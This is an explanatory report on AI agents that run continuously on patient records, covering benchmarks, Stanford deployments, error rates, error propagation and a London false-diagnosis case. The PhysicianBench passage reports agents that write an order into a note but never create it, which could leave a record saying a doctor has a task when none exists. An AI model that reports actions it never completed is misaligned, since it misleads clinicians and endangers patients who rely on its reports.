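# AI agents that run continuously on patient records: monitoring, failure recovery and accountability

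## What a continuously running agent does with patient records

Hospitals and medical practices have begun to run AI agents on their patient records. An agent is a program that uses a large language model (the type of system behind ChatGPT, which reads and produces text) to operate other software. Unlike a chatbot, which responds when someone asks a question, an agent on patient records may run day and night, picking up letters and test results as they arrive, ranking them by urgency, and filing them or passing them to staff. For many of these items, no one looks at the result. This way of working changes which failures matter, how staff can find them, and who is accountable for them.

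### How information moves through a practice

Information about a patient comes from many places. A laboratory returns blood test results to the clinician who ordered them. A hospital specialist writes to the family doctor after a consultation. A nurse types a note. A doctor enters an order, which is an instruction such as to give a drug, take an X-ray or refer the patient elsewhere. Nearly all this information ends up in the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which a hospital or practice keeps its patients' records, orders and messages. Clinicians have an inbox there for results and letters that someone must look at. In many practices, clerical staff process incoming letters before they reach that inbox. They match each letter to the right patient, attach codes (standard terms for diagnoses, tests and procedures that software can search), and judge whether a doctor needs to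 see it today, this week or not at all.

The clinical data pipeline is the chain of systems that carries patient information from its source to the decisions and actions that use it. A triage step is a point in that pipeline where a person or a program ranks an item by urgency and sends it to a person, a queue or the patient's file. Triage steps carry clinical risk, even though they look like clerical work, because nobody may read a filed letter until the patient next comes in.

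Programs that read patient records need them in a predictable form. Health systems commonly exchange records using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard that divides them into typed pieces of data. A blood pressure reading, a prescription and an appointment each have their own set of fields. Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) describes how one hospital system came to rely on FHIR. The engineers there began with the EHR's reporting database, which refreshes only once a night, too late for clinicians who need current data. They then added live messages in HL7v2, an older messaging standard, but found the two sources hard to reconcile. FHIR solved much of that problem, though the engineers still had to do a good deal of work to make the data complete and timely. Even with a good language model, an agent that works from a nightly copy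 will not have that morning's blood results.

### From answering to acting

A language model can act on patient records only through tools, which are functions in ordinary software. One tool might fetch a patient's last five potassium results, and another might put a task in a doctor's inbox. A surrounding program gives the model a description of each tool. When the model's output names a tool and fills in the inputs, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model processes next.

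In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, an article for the trade association of EHR vendors, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) describe an agent that works in a loop. It makes a plan, takes a step, checks the result and revises the plan, repeating until the task is done, a person takes over or the run ends. Their example is a colonoscopy referral. An assistant that only generates text might draft a scheduling message for staff to send. An agent could find the eligible patient, verify the required information, contact her, offer times, book one and send the preparation instructions, involving a person only if it flags a problem.

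In this report, an agent worker is an AI agent that runs on a schedule or whenever new data arrive, chooses its own steps, and acts on records through software tools. Several systems that hospitals already use meet only one or two of these conditions, so they don't count as agent workers.

Scout, a chatbot that searches patient records at Duke University's health system, chooses its own steps. Given a question about one patient, it searches notes, laboratory results, medications and reports in several rounds and returns an answer with citations. Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, counted 80,465 tasks by 2,635 users over 11 months. But a user started every task, each task concerned a single patient, and Scout could not process patients in batches.

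A fixed alert rule, by contrast, runs unprompted on every new value and always performs the same single step, such as showing a warning when potassium exceeds a set limit. Some hospitals have replaced the simple limit with a statistical model. The University of Kansas Health System has used one since 2013 to catch emergencies early, according to KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* (2026). The health system's information chief gives sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, as the typical case. The model's calculation is more complex than a single limit, but it still flags cases for a caregiver to act on.

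Scheduled automations that use a language model are harder to classify. The best documented come from ChatEHR, a system that Stanford Medicine built for its own hospitals. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform extracts the relevant part of a patient's record, for instance by date range or type of visit, and sends it to one of several language models. If the record is too long for the model, the platform splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel. Most of the data arrive as FHIR, but some, such as referral records and information on organ transplants, come in other formats. Clinicians can use the platform through a chat window inside the EHR, and the hospital can also use it through automations, which Shah and colleagues define as "static combinations of prompts and data that perform a fixed task".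 An event can trigger an automation, a batch job can run it over a list of patients, or a user can start it.

Stanford has seven automations in routine use. They determine whether patients are eligible for transfers and programs, detect suspected events, and extract essential data. Among them are:

- screening for patients who could move to a unit for less acute cases
- screening for patients who may be suitable for inpatient hospice care
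- screening for surgical patients whom a co-management service should also see
- surveillance for infections at the site of an operation

*ChatEHR automation supports enhanced surveillance of surgical site infections* (Tsering, 2026) reports a pilot of the infection automation, in which a language model reads the notes of patients who have had colorectal surgery and lists those who may meet the criteria for an infection. The list goes into a report that quality reviewers already used, and the reviewers decide which patients meet the criteria. People also decide what to do with the results of the other screening tools. Among the hospice candidates whom users confirmed, 20% were referred for inpatient hospice care. The co-management service saw 50% of its confirmed candidates.

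ChatEHR's automations therefore fall just outside the definition. They can start without a user's request, but Stanford's staff fixed the prompt, the data and the output's destination, and the model does not determine the next step. Because the task is known beforehand, Stanford can test each automation before and after launch on a set of cases with agreed answers. Shah and colleagues found that no set of benchmarks could do the same for the chat window, where users may ask anything.

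| System | What starts a run | What sets the steps | What it does with the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on the record (Scout) | A user's question | The model, within one patient's record | Shows the user an answer |
| Fixed alert rule | A new value | A written rule | Shows a warning |
| Scheduled automation (ChatEHR) | An event, a batch job or a user | A fixed prompt and fixed data | Adds to a list or report for staff |
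| Agent worker | An event or a schedule | The model, within the tools it has | Changes the record, files items, sends tasks |

### One full cycle

In a hypothetical group of practices that pools its incoming documents, an agent reads 1,000 documents a day, of which 20 need action the same day. The agent codes each document and then either escalates it (hands the case to a named person or role who must respond) or auto-files it (closes the item without anyone having looked at it).

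Although the group is invented, its volume is realistic. Intermountain Health, a 33-hospital system based in Salt Lake City, told Becker's Hospital Review that its agent had triaged more than 150,000 IT help desk requests in five months, or about 1,000 a day. Doing the same with clinical documents could save staff a lot of time. At Stanford, the transfer automation spares staff a manual review of about 120 charts a day, which is roughly four hours of work, or two minutes a chart. At that pace, 1,000 documents would take about 33 hours of staff time every day.

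One cycle of the agent's work might begin on a Tuesday, when a scanned letter from a heart clinic arrives in the document queue and triggers a run. In the reading step, software turns the scan into text, and the agent uses its tools to match the letter to a patient and fetch her medication list and recent blood results. The letter reports a dangerously high potassium level and asks the practice to stop one of her tablets and repeat the test. In the decision step, the model classifies the letter as needing action today and selects the codes. In the action step, tool calls write the codes into the record, attach the letter and put a task in the duty doctor's inbox. The agent then stores its state, recording that it has finished with the document, what happened to it, and that a repeat potassium test is outstanding. A minute later, the next document triggers another run. When the repeat result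 arrives on Thursday, the agent handles it using the codes and the reminder it wrote on Tuesday.

If the model had classed the letter as routine, every later step would still have run smoothly. The letter would be in the right patient's record, correctly coded, but the doctor would have no task.

*Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale that runs from tools that explain medical terms, through tools that extract data from a record and tools that make recommendations, to agents that plan and use software under human supervision. Its example of the top level is an agent that assembles earlier results, drafts an order and queues it for sign-off, a person's approval of an agent's output before it takes effect. The practice group's agent goes beyond the top level. A person reads the letters it escalates, but those it auto-files take effect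 without sign-off. If the agent works perfectly, it auto-files 980 documents a day.

### What changes when no one is asking

The most obvious difference between a continuously running agent and a single chatbot query is that nobody is waiting for the agent's answer. Scout's users waited a median of 39.9 seconds for theirs. If nothing came back, or the answer looked odd, the person who had asked was there to notice and could open the cited source. If the scanning software starts delivering blank pages to the practice group's agent at two on a Sunday morning, the agent may code and file them, and its log will show every job complete. This is a silent failure, in which the system keeps running and reports success while its output is wrong or missing.

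State also carries over from one run to the next. As Duke deployed it, Scout kept no memory between tasks, so a bad answer could not affect the next task unless a person carried it over. An agent worker needs some memory, if only to avoid handling the same letter twice, and a mistake in that memory remains for later runs. If the agent wrongly records on Tuesday that the repeat test has been done, Thursday's run starts from a false premise. Few research systems deal with this problem. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies of medical agents built on language models and scored each on a list of capabilities. About a third had full persistent memory, with control over what was stored and retrieved. Only one of the 49 both took in new knowledge continuously and had explicit rules for discarding outdated information.

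An agent also makes more errors because it handles more documents. A clinician who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, with a 1% error rate, will get a wrong answer about once every five days, and will be looking at it when it comes. At the same error rate, an agent that processes 1,000 documents a day will produce 10 wrong results a day, or 3,650 a year. Most will concern routine letters and do little harm. The mistakes that matter most are among the 20 urgent documents. A missed escalation is a case that the agent should have handed to a person but didn't. If the agent misses one urgent document in 20, that is one patient a day, or 365 a year. At one in 100, a rate that would look excellent in a test report, it still misses 73 a year.

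A running agent's surroundings also change, as when a laboratory renames a test, a hospital redesigns its discharge letter, or a vendor retires a version of the language model. Drift is a change over time in the data, the model or the surrounding software that alters the agent's error rate. Duke's deployment of Scout gives an ordinary example of how drift can start. Between May and July 2026, Scout's operators phased out the option to search a patient's whole history, which 31.7% of tasks had used in May, and replaced it with a two-year window. People at a screen can see such a change and ask for something else, but an unattended agent that depended on the old setting might have continued with less of the record.

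A standing trigger can also keep firing after the circumstances it was set up for have changed. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) recounts how an automated note-taker from the company Otter joined a meeting of hospital physicians in Ontario in 2024 through a recurring calendar invitation. The note-taker worked as configured, transcribing their discussion of seven patients and emailing a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, but the list was out of date and included people who no longer worked at the hospital.

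Finally, an agent's output can become input to later steps. A clinician can dismiss a chatbot's wrong answer without changing the record, but a clinical code that an agent writes stays in the record. The recall system that invites patients to check-ups, the prescribing software, other agents and the agent's own next run can all then use it. Error propagation occurs when later steps use a wrong item as if it were correct.

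Much of this applies to fixed automation too. A ChatEHR batch job, for example, works at volume with nobody waiting for each answer, and it depends on data formats that may change. But an agent also chooses its own steps, so two similar letters may lead to different searches and tool calls, and testing one sequence of steps gives little evidence about the others. Roberts and Kowalczyk conclude that checking whether the answer was right is no longer enough. An organisation also has to check whether the agent completed the right workflow, used only permitted actions and escalated when it should have.

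### How far such systems are in use

Most agents in hospitals so far do administrative work, according to executives who spoke to Becker's Hospital Review in February 2026. Besides the help-desk agent, Intermountain has agents that cancel, reschedule and confirm appointments, and a tool that compares clinical documentation with insurers' requirements. Northwestern Medicine in Chicago reported early success with coding and documentation support, where it can accept some errors, but its vice president of information services said high-stakes clinical use was "in the first inning". Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents, because governance, security and monitoring had to come first. HonorHealth in Arizona was using agents for follow-up after discharge and for testing before surgery, but had not yet extended them beyond the departments that tried them. In October,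 *The AI tools health systems still won’t deploy* (Bruce, 2026) covered the uses of AI that leaders, including Mass General Brigham's digital chief, continued to rule out.

Roberts and Kowalczyk point out that agent-like functions often sit in workflows that nobody has formally classed as clinical. They expect the next wave in areas such as referral intake, insurers' prior authorisation and follow-up of patients on registries. The practice group might well class its agent's handling of incoming documents as administrative too, although 20 of the day's documents need action before evening.

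Surveys report higher adoption than the interviews suggest, but none gives a sound estimate of national use. The most quoted survey comes from Imprivata, a digital security company. Of the 250 health security and AI strategy officials it surveyed, 28% reported agents in production and another 44% were piloting or testing them, according to Bettelheim. 88% expected agents to work with at least some autonomy, and 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department. That last figure covers AI tools of every kind, so it does not show that 72% of organisations have unapproved agents. Imprivata also has a commercial interest in the results, because access control is its line of business. Its *Securing the Rise of Agentic AI in Healthcare* warns that runaway automation could halt a hospital much as ransomware does, and argues for access controls on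 agents.

Black Book Research's *Healthcare Leaders Identify Priorities for Agentic AI Adoption in 2027-2028* (2026), a November press release on a newer survey, reports that 52.7% of 182 US operators, including hospitals, medical groups and health plans, have at least one live workflow that uses agents. The firm picked its panel by role and states that the results are not national adoption rates. The rise from 28% to 52.7% is not evidence of two months of growth, because the two surveys asked different people different questions. Only 36.8% of the operators in the Black Book survey rated their organisations very or fully ready to govern agents that act within set policies while people handle the exceptions. The practice group's agent works in much this way when it files 980 documents and escalates 20.

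A hospital that wants to leave an agent running overnight will find few published studies of agents with the features that unattended work requires. Of the 49 studies that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed, three (about 6%) had full event-triggered activation, meaning that the agent monitors outside signals and starts work without a prompt. One had it in part and 45 lacked it. One of the three, Agent Hospital, is a simulated hospital. About 12% of the studies let a person confirm, approve or redirect the agent in the middle of a run, and 86% had no such checkpoint. About 4% had robust error recovery, with fault detection, retries and fallback procedures. None had full drift detection and correction. The reviewers gave no credit for a mechanism that a study asserted without showing how it worked. The reviewed papers also date from October 2023 to June 2025 and mostly describe prototypes, so the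 percentages don't show what hospitals run now, and a commercial product may have safeguards that no paper describes.

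## How often agents get work on patient records wrong

Published error rates for agents measure different things, and a rate that looks small in one unit can be large in another. The per-step error rate is the share of individual steps, such as searches, classifications or tool calls, that go wrong. The per-task error rate is the share of tasks that end in a wrong result. The number of errors per day is the per-task rate multiplied by the number of tasks the agent handles in a day.

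### From steps to days

Suppose the practice group's agent takes ten steps to process each document, and a single wrong step makes the result wrong. If it gets 99.9% of steps right, it will get about 10 of the day's 1,000 documents wrong. If it gets 99% of steps right, it will get about 96 wrong.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% success per step, that is about 82% over 20 steps and 37% over 100. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that work through long tasks, treats this exponential decline as the textbook picture. The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, and that no mistake is repaired before the task ends.

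The same multiplication applies to a day's work. If an agent handles 1,000 documents a day and gets 1% of them wrong, independently of each other, it will have an error-free day about once in 23,000 days. For most days to be error-free, it could get no more than one document in about 1,450 wrong.

An overall success rate can hide the errors that matter most. If 20 of 1,000 documents were urgent, an agent that auto-filed all of them would classify 98% correctly but miss every urgent one. Studies of triage therefore report both sensitivity, the share of cases needing attention that the system flags, and specificity, the share of other cases that it doesn't flag. This agent would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

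Neither assumption behind the formula holds for real agents. For one thing, errors tend to cluster. If an agent writes 100 letters of 20 steps each and gets 20 of the 2,000 steps wrong, its error rate is 1% per step. Scattered at random, those errors would spoil about 18 letters, but the same 20 errors would spoil only four letters if they fell five to a letter.

One reason errors bunch together is that a model works from the text of its own earlier steps, including any mistakes. Earlier errors then make later ones more likely, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls self-conditioning. In a manual reading of failed runs on three general tests for agents, roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of failures resembled self-conditioning, though judging which step was wrong is partly subjective. Errors also bunch because some documents are harder than others. A badly scanned letter may cause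 errors at several steps, and again on every later attempt.

Agents also repair some of their mistakes. If a search for blood results comes back empty, an agent can try another search term, and the failed step does no harm. So a per-step error rate is a poor predictor of the per-task rate unless someone has measured how often the agent recovers.

Errors also cluster across documents. If a laboratory changes the layout of its reports, the agent may misread every report that arrives that morning. An average of ten errors a day could mean ten every day, or 29 days with none followed by one day with 300.

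### Success on specialist consultations

Measuring the per-task rate directly avoids these assumptions. Researchers usually do this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with agreed criteria for success. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks adapted from real electronic consultations, in which a family doctor asks a specialist a question, and the specialist reads the patient's record and writes back with advice. The records came from Stanford's data warehouse, with identities removed and some details altered, and a panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. The agents worked on a FHIR server, where they could search the record and create prescriptions, referrals and messages. A task took 27 tool calls on average. The tasks contain 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent succeeded at a task only if it passed every checkpoint in it.

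In one task, a patient with adrenal insufficiency, a shortage of hormones including cortisol, reports worsening tiredness and unstable blood pressure. The agent has to find the current hydrocortisone dose and recent test results, judge whether the dose is adequate, propose a new one, create a cardiology referral, and write a plan that covers what to do if the symptoms persist. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the six checkpoints in the run that Liu and colleagues show on the benchmark's website.

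Of the 12 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single run. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 31.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3%. The best open-source model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 18.7%.

About half of the failed checkpoints, averaged over the models, concerned clinical reasoning. The researchers looked more closely at GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions were rare. More often, the agent's reasoning was broadly correct but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Another 19% of failed checkpoints concerned actions, where the most common fault was that the agent wrote the correct order in its note but never created it in the system. In the practice group, the equivalent would be an agent noting in the record that the duty doctor has a task when no task exists.

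The results also show why *p*ⁿ is a poor guide to how a particular agent will perform. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task, against 25 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.7. By that formula, the extra steps should have lowered its chance of success. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that its answers had a firmer basis because it searched the record more deeply. More steps don't guarantee success, since Kimi-K2.6 made as many calls as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of tasks.

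Specialist consultations are harder than sorting mail, and a long piece of work fails for a single omission, so a score of 46.3% does not mean that an agent would mishandle half of a practice's letters. The models are also no longer the newest. In June 2026 the public leaderboard still listed the same 12, none from the GPT-5.6, GPT-6 or Claude 5 series.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

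Language models can produce different outputs from the same input, so a single test run doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds. Liu and colleagues ran every task three times. GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on about 57% of tasks, and all three times on 28%. If every run had independently had a 46.3% chance of success, the figures would have been about 85% and 10%. If success had depended only on the task, both would have been 46.3%. The actual results lie between these extremes. The model reliably completes some tasks, reliably fails others, and has mixed results on the rest.

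The at-least-once rate is useful when someone can recognise the good result and discard the others, as a programmer can by running the code. The practice group's agent handles each letter once, so nobody chooses among its attempts. The single-run rate predicts how many of a day's 1,000 different letters will go wrong. The all-runs rate helps the group decide how far to trust a trial. Only about 60% of GPT-5.5's successes in any one run came from tasks that it completed all three times. An agent that files a heart clinic's letter correctly in a trial may still misfile a nearly identical letter the following week.

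Newer models show the same gap in tests of office work outside medicine. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software, *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) tests them on auditing, and *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) covers business workflows. The last column of the table gives the share of tasks that agents would have completed in every run if runs were independent and all tasks were equally hard.

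| Benchmark | Model | Success in one run | Success in all runs | All runs, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% (3 runs) | 10% |
| *CRM-Agent-Bench* | Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% (3 runs) | 58% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% (8 runs) | 5% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% (8 runs) | 0.1% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) | under 0.1% |
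| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% (20 runs) | under 0.1% |

In every row, failures cluster in particular tasks far more than they would by chance. Consistency also depends on the type of work. GPT-6 Astra kept four-fifths of its single-run score over 20 runs of business workflows, but less than a third over eight runs of auditing. A hospital can't assume that a model that is consistent on one kind of document will be consistent on another.

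*Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) gave a clinical agent the same inputs repeatedly and compared its actions as well as its scores. The agent could receive the same score each time while filing a materially different order. Some orders went to an address that the record server rejects, but the test environment still reported success to the agent. The study shows that this happens but gives no general rate.

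### Finding the right patient and the right episode

A patient's record may hold several hospital admissions, each with its own scans, drugs and test results, so an agent has to find the right admission as well as the right patient. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 126 data-analysis tasks built from de-identified hospital records. In each task, the agent had to find the evidence for a given patient and episode of care, line up measurements taken at different times, and run an analysis. It also had to submit its intermediate files so that the researchers could check how it had reached its answer.

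One study traced where the work first failed in 1,010 results from ten set-ups, which ran two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, in five ways each. The agent had the right patient in 89.0% of the results, but both the right patient and the right episode in only 5.8%. Typical faults included linking one chest X-ray to an admission twice, which changes the data before any analysis begins. None of the results passed the subsequent check on the analysis itself.

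The tasks were deliberately hard, so 5.8% is not an estimate for everyday work. The strongest system, GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's coding software Codex, was not part of that breakdown. It gave the right final answer in 54.0% of tasks but met every requirement in only 29.4%. Across the ten set-ups, 111 of 194 correct answers came from an invalid analysis, which a test that marks only final answers would have missed. Half of those 111 failed first on the episode.

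For the practice group, the equivalent mistake would be to attach a drug change from a patient's March admission to her June admission. Checking her name and date of birth would not reveal the mistake, because both admissions are hers.

### How serious the errors are

None of these benchmarks measures how much harm a wrong answer might do, but *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) graded errors by their clinical significance. The study used the records of 811 people treated in Munich for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors manage over years. The median patient had 55 documents. The test had 469 questions about 100 of these patients. Two oncologists answered each question independently, and a senior haematologist settled their disagreements.

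The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that the hospital could run on its own machines. Over ten runs, the agent agreed with the experts 79.6% of the time on average, compared with 75.8% for the same model given as much of the record as would fit. In one run that the researchers examined in detail, 115 answers differed at least partly from the experts'. Many of these were defensible, and in 11 cases the agent was right and the experts' answer was wrong. But 33 of the 469 answers, or 7.0%, contained clinically significant errors.

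Clinically significant errors were about as common on simple questions as on hard ones. They occurred in 14 of 200 answers at the simplest level, 12 of 179 at the middle level and 7 of 90 at the hardest, which is 7 or 8% at each level. Average agreement, however, fell from 86.1% on questions that a single entry could answer to 65.1% on those that required applying criteria across many documents. A practice that gave its agent only easy lookups might therefore reduce total errors without reducing clinically significant ones. The error counts are small, though, and come from one run of one model.

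Experts disagreed with each other on 13.6% of questions, slightly more than the agent's combined rate of 12.2% for significant and insignificant errors. The risks can still be quite different, because the researchers classed 58% of the agent's errors as clinically significant, but only 19% of the disagreements between experts.

### Two tools in live use at Stanford

Unlike benchmarks, studies in working hospitals include current patients and staff who act on the output. One weakness of these studies is that busy clinicians check only some of the results.

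Stanford's MedAgentBrief drafts summaries of hospital stays every night. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a language model writes a first version from the admission notes and the latest progress note, then works through the remaining notes in date order, tagging each new statement with its source. A final pass checks for unsupported claims. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that in a ten-week pilot with 11 physicians, the tool used Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced 1,274 summaries covering 384 discharges. Physicians used the drafts in 57% of discharges.

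Physicians rated the safety of 100 unedited summaries written by the tool. Of these, 25 left something out, 20 contained inaccuracies and two contained hallucinations, which are statements with no basis in the record. The physicians saw no potential for harm in 88. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators later reviewed it and concluded that it posed no risk. Nobody reported potential for severe harm.

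Finding no severe case among 100 is encouraging for drafts that a physician reads, but even in a random sample it would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. This sample was not random, since 88 of the 100 ratings concerned summaries that physicians had chosen to use. The omissions, which included discharge plans for stable conditions and uncertainty about a diagnosis, were also the kind that physicians could spot on review, but nobody would review an auto-filed document.

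SCM Navigator, mentioned earlier, screens surgical patients for Stanford's co-management service, in which hospital physicians help surgeons care for people with complex medical conditions. It is not an agent worker, but it does triage patients using live records. Wang, Keyes and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Deployment and Evaluation of an EHR-integrated, Large Language Model-Powered Tool*. For each of the next day's operations, the tool gives OpenAI's o3-mini the anaesthetist's assessment and the medication list, and the model applies written criteria. It returns a strong flag, a weak flag or no flag, with a short explanation for the physician who decides.

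On 232 past cases, o3-mini matched the researchers' agreed labels 96% of the time. Physicians' routine decisions matched those labels 75% of the time, mainly because the physicians missed nearly half of the eligible patients. In live use from September 2025 to February 2026, the tool screened 6,193 cases, and physicians recorded a decision on 1,077 of them (17%). Measured against those decisions, the tool's sensitivity was 0.94 and its specificity was 0.74, although the paper's discussion lists specificity as 0.78.

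An agent with a sensitivity of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.74 would miss about one of the practice group's 20 urgent documents each day and escalate about 255 of the other 980. Only 7% of the escalated documents would be urgent. At Stanford, a higher share of flagged cases (58%) was suitable because eligible patients are far more common among surgical cases than urgent documents are in a practice's mail.

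There are two reasons to think the true sensitivity is lower than 0.94. First, physicians could see the tool's result before giving their own judgment, and the earlier phase had shown that they overlook many eligible patients. If the tool and the physician both missed someone, the study counted that as a correct result. Second, physicians responded more often to flagged cases. The published rates imply that about 45% of the cases with a recorded decision were flagged, compared with 26% of all cases. If the flagged and unflagged cases with a recorded decision are typical of all flagged and unflagged cases, weighting them to match the full caseload gives a sensitivity of about 0.87.

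Wang and colleagues also examined why the tool and the physicians disagreed. In 19 cases, a physician wanted to see a patient whom the tool had not flagged. The model had misapplied clear criteria in only two. The written criteria were incomplete in seven, and the anaesthetist's notes were incomplete in two. Two patients developed complications after screening, and the other six cases involved mistakes by physicians or on the feedback form. The largest group of false alarms were patients who met some criteria but whom the physician didn't consider complex enough. Others were due for intensive care, which the service does not cover, or belonged to an outside medical group that the record didn't mention. A better language model would correct few of these errors, because most arose from the criteria, the records or the way the service works.

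### Heavier workloads and newer models

The number of tasks an agent takes on at once can also affect its accuracy. Klang, Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York gave agents mixed batches of 5 to 80 tasks (*Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, 2026). The tasks were finding research abstracts, extracting fields from discharge notes and calculating doses. Either a single agent received the whole batch, or a controlling program sent each task to a separate agent with one tool.

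As batches grew from 5 to 80 tasks, the single agent's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 16.6%, while accuracy with separate agents fell from 90.6% to 65.3%. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to context, the text a model processes at each step. A single agent's context accumulates material from dozens of unrelated tasks, whereas a separate agent's context contains only what its task needs. This evidence suggests that the practice group would do better to start a fresh run for each letter than to process the morning's post in one run.

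The size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The experiment used four small or old models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B. Some of the largest single-agent batches on the Llama and Qwen models returned no usable answer. GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four, stayed above 91% at every batch size when each task had its own agent, but dropped to 33.9% when one agent handled all 80 tasks.

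Newer models have taken other clinical tests. On Vals AI's *MedScribe leaderboard* (2026), which covers help with doctors' administrative paperwork, Claude Opus 5.5 led in October with 91.4%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.9%. The gap between these scores and GPT-5.5's 46.3% on specialist consultations does not measure progress, because the tasks are different. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a September benchmark built on records of patients over time, tested ten models and found none close to the maximum score on any task.

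### What scores cannot tell about months of operation

Benchmarks usually give the agent a clean start. Liu and colleagues created a new copy of the record system for every task and deleted it afterwards, so that nothing could carry over. This makes the comparison between models fair but excludes any failure that depends on the agent's memory. *Asclepius* (2026), which presents a system for longer clinical work, notes that earlier clinical agents and their tests "remain single-patient and untimed". An agent with a queue has to handle many patients, some of whom need urgent attention.

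Few researchers study how well agents keep working over time. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) surveyed 262 papers relevant to validating agents in medicine and other fields. They classed 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a system remains valid over time. These figures don't measure the papers' quality, and a single reviewer chose which papers to include.

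The two Stanford studies lasted ten weeks and about five months, and physicians read the output throughout. SCM Navigator's published sensitivity was calculated over the whole period, so it would not show a decline between September and February. Its developers also fixed the prompt before launch, but a hospital will probably have to change the prompt, the model and the criteria over several years, and any of these changes can cause drift.

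A test of this size is unlikely to catch rare failures. If one document in 10,000 has a layout that makes the agent read the wrong patient's name, a benchmark of 100 representative documents has about a 1% chance of including one. The practice group would receive such a document about every ten days.

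## How one error spreads through the record

An error rate counts mistakes when an agent makes them. A mistake in a patient's record can then cause others (error propagation), because people and programs rely on the record.

Records can fill with errors in other ways too. Unrelated mistakes can accumulate. If the practice group's agent gets ten documents wrong each day for ten different reasons, the group will have 300 wrong entries after a month, and correcting one does not fix the others. A shared cause can also affect many records directly, as when a new laboratory layout makes the agent misread 300 reports in a morning. One software repair prevents more of these errors, but staff still have to find the 300 patients.

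An error in a single document can spread to other records. Suppose the agent wrongly codes a patient as diabetic. A screening service picks up the code and invites her to an appointment. The agent also mentions diabetes in a referral letter, and the hospital copies it into its own record. Three organisations now hold a wrong entry, and deleting the original leaves the other two in place until someone traces and corrects them. Each of the 300 misread laboratory reports could start a similar chain.

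### The London screening invitation

In 2025 a healthy man in his mid-twenties in London was invited to diabetic eye screening, a regular check for people with diabetes, although he had never had the disease. The fullest account is *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025), an article in Fortune, which reviewed his records.

The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document. Around the time of that visit, a summary marked as generated by Annie appeared in his record. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, attributed them to "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", and did not mention tonsillitis. It also listed type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. The document supposedly came from "Health Hospital" at 456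 Care Road, Health City.

A staff member who summarised records for the practice noticed the mistake and began to correct it, according to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS. But the summariser got distracted and saved the original version instead.

When the screening invitation came, the man worried briefly, then decided it must be an administrative error. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day, and the nurse asked about his diabetes. They looked through his history together and found the AI summaries. Without that appointment, he might well have ignored the letter and left the diagnosis in his record.

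Noble called the case a one-off human error and said a person has to review every document before the practice files it. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. The reviewer had already caught this error, so software that refused to save a draft after a reviewer had started correcting it would have stopped the error there. Even before the review, a program could have looked up "Health Hospital" in a directory and found no such place.

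### From a code to a screening list

Nolan writes that the invitation was "presumedly" based on the false summary. Nobody has published a record tracing the invitation back to the summary, and the article does not establish whether the practice saved a diabetes code along with the text. Such a code would have produced the invitation by a well-documented route.

England's official guidance, *Diabetic eye screening* (2026), describes how a diabetes code in a patient's record leads to a screening invitation. A general practice records the diagnosis with a code from SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. Every month, a national system called GP2DRS extracts the details of patients with diabetes codes and shares them with the local screening service. The service loads the extract into its software, compares it with its existing list and sends invitations. The practice doesn't need the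 patient's consent to share these details, though patients can object. The guidance dates from March 2026, so it describes the system as it stood some months after the London case.

Each month the service compares the extract with its own list and investigates anyone who appears in only one of them. This can find a patient whose details were lost in transfer, but not one whose practice entered the wrong diagnosis, because the wrong code will appear in both places.

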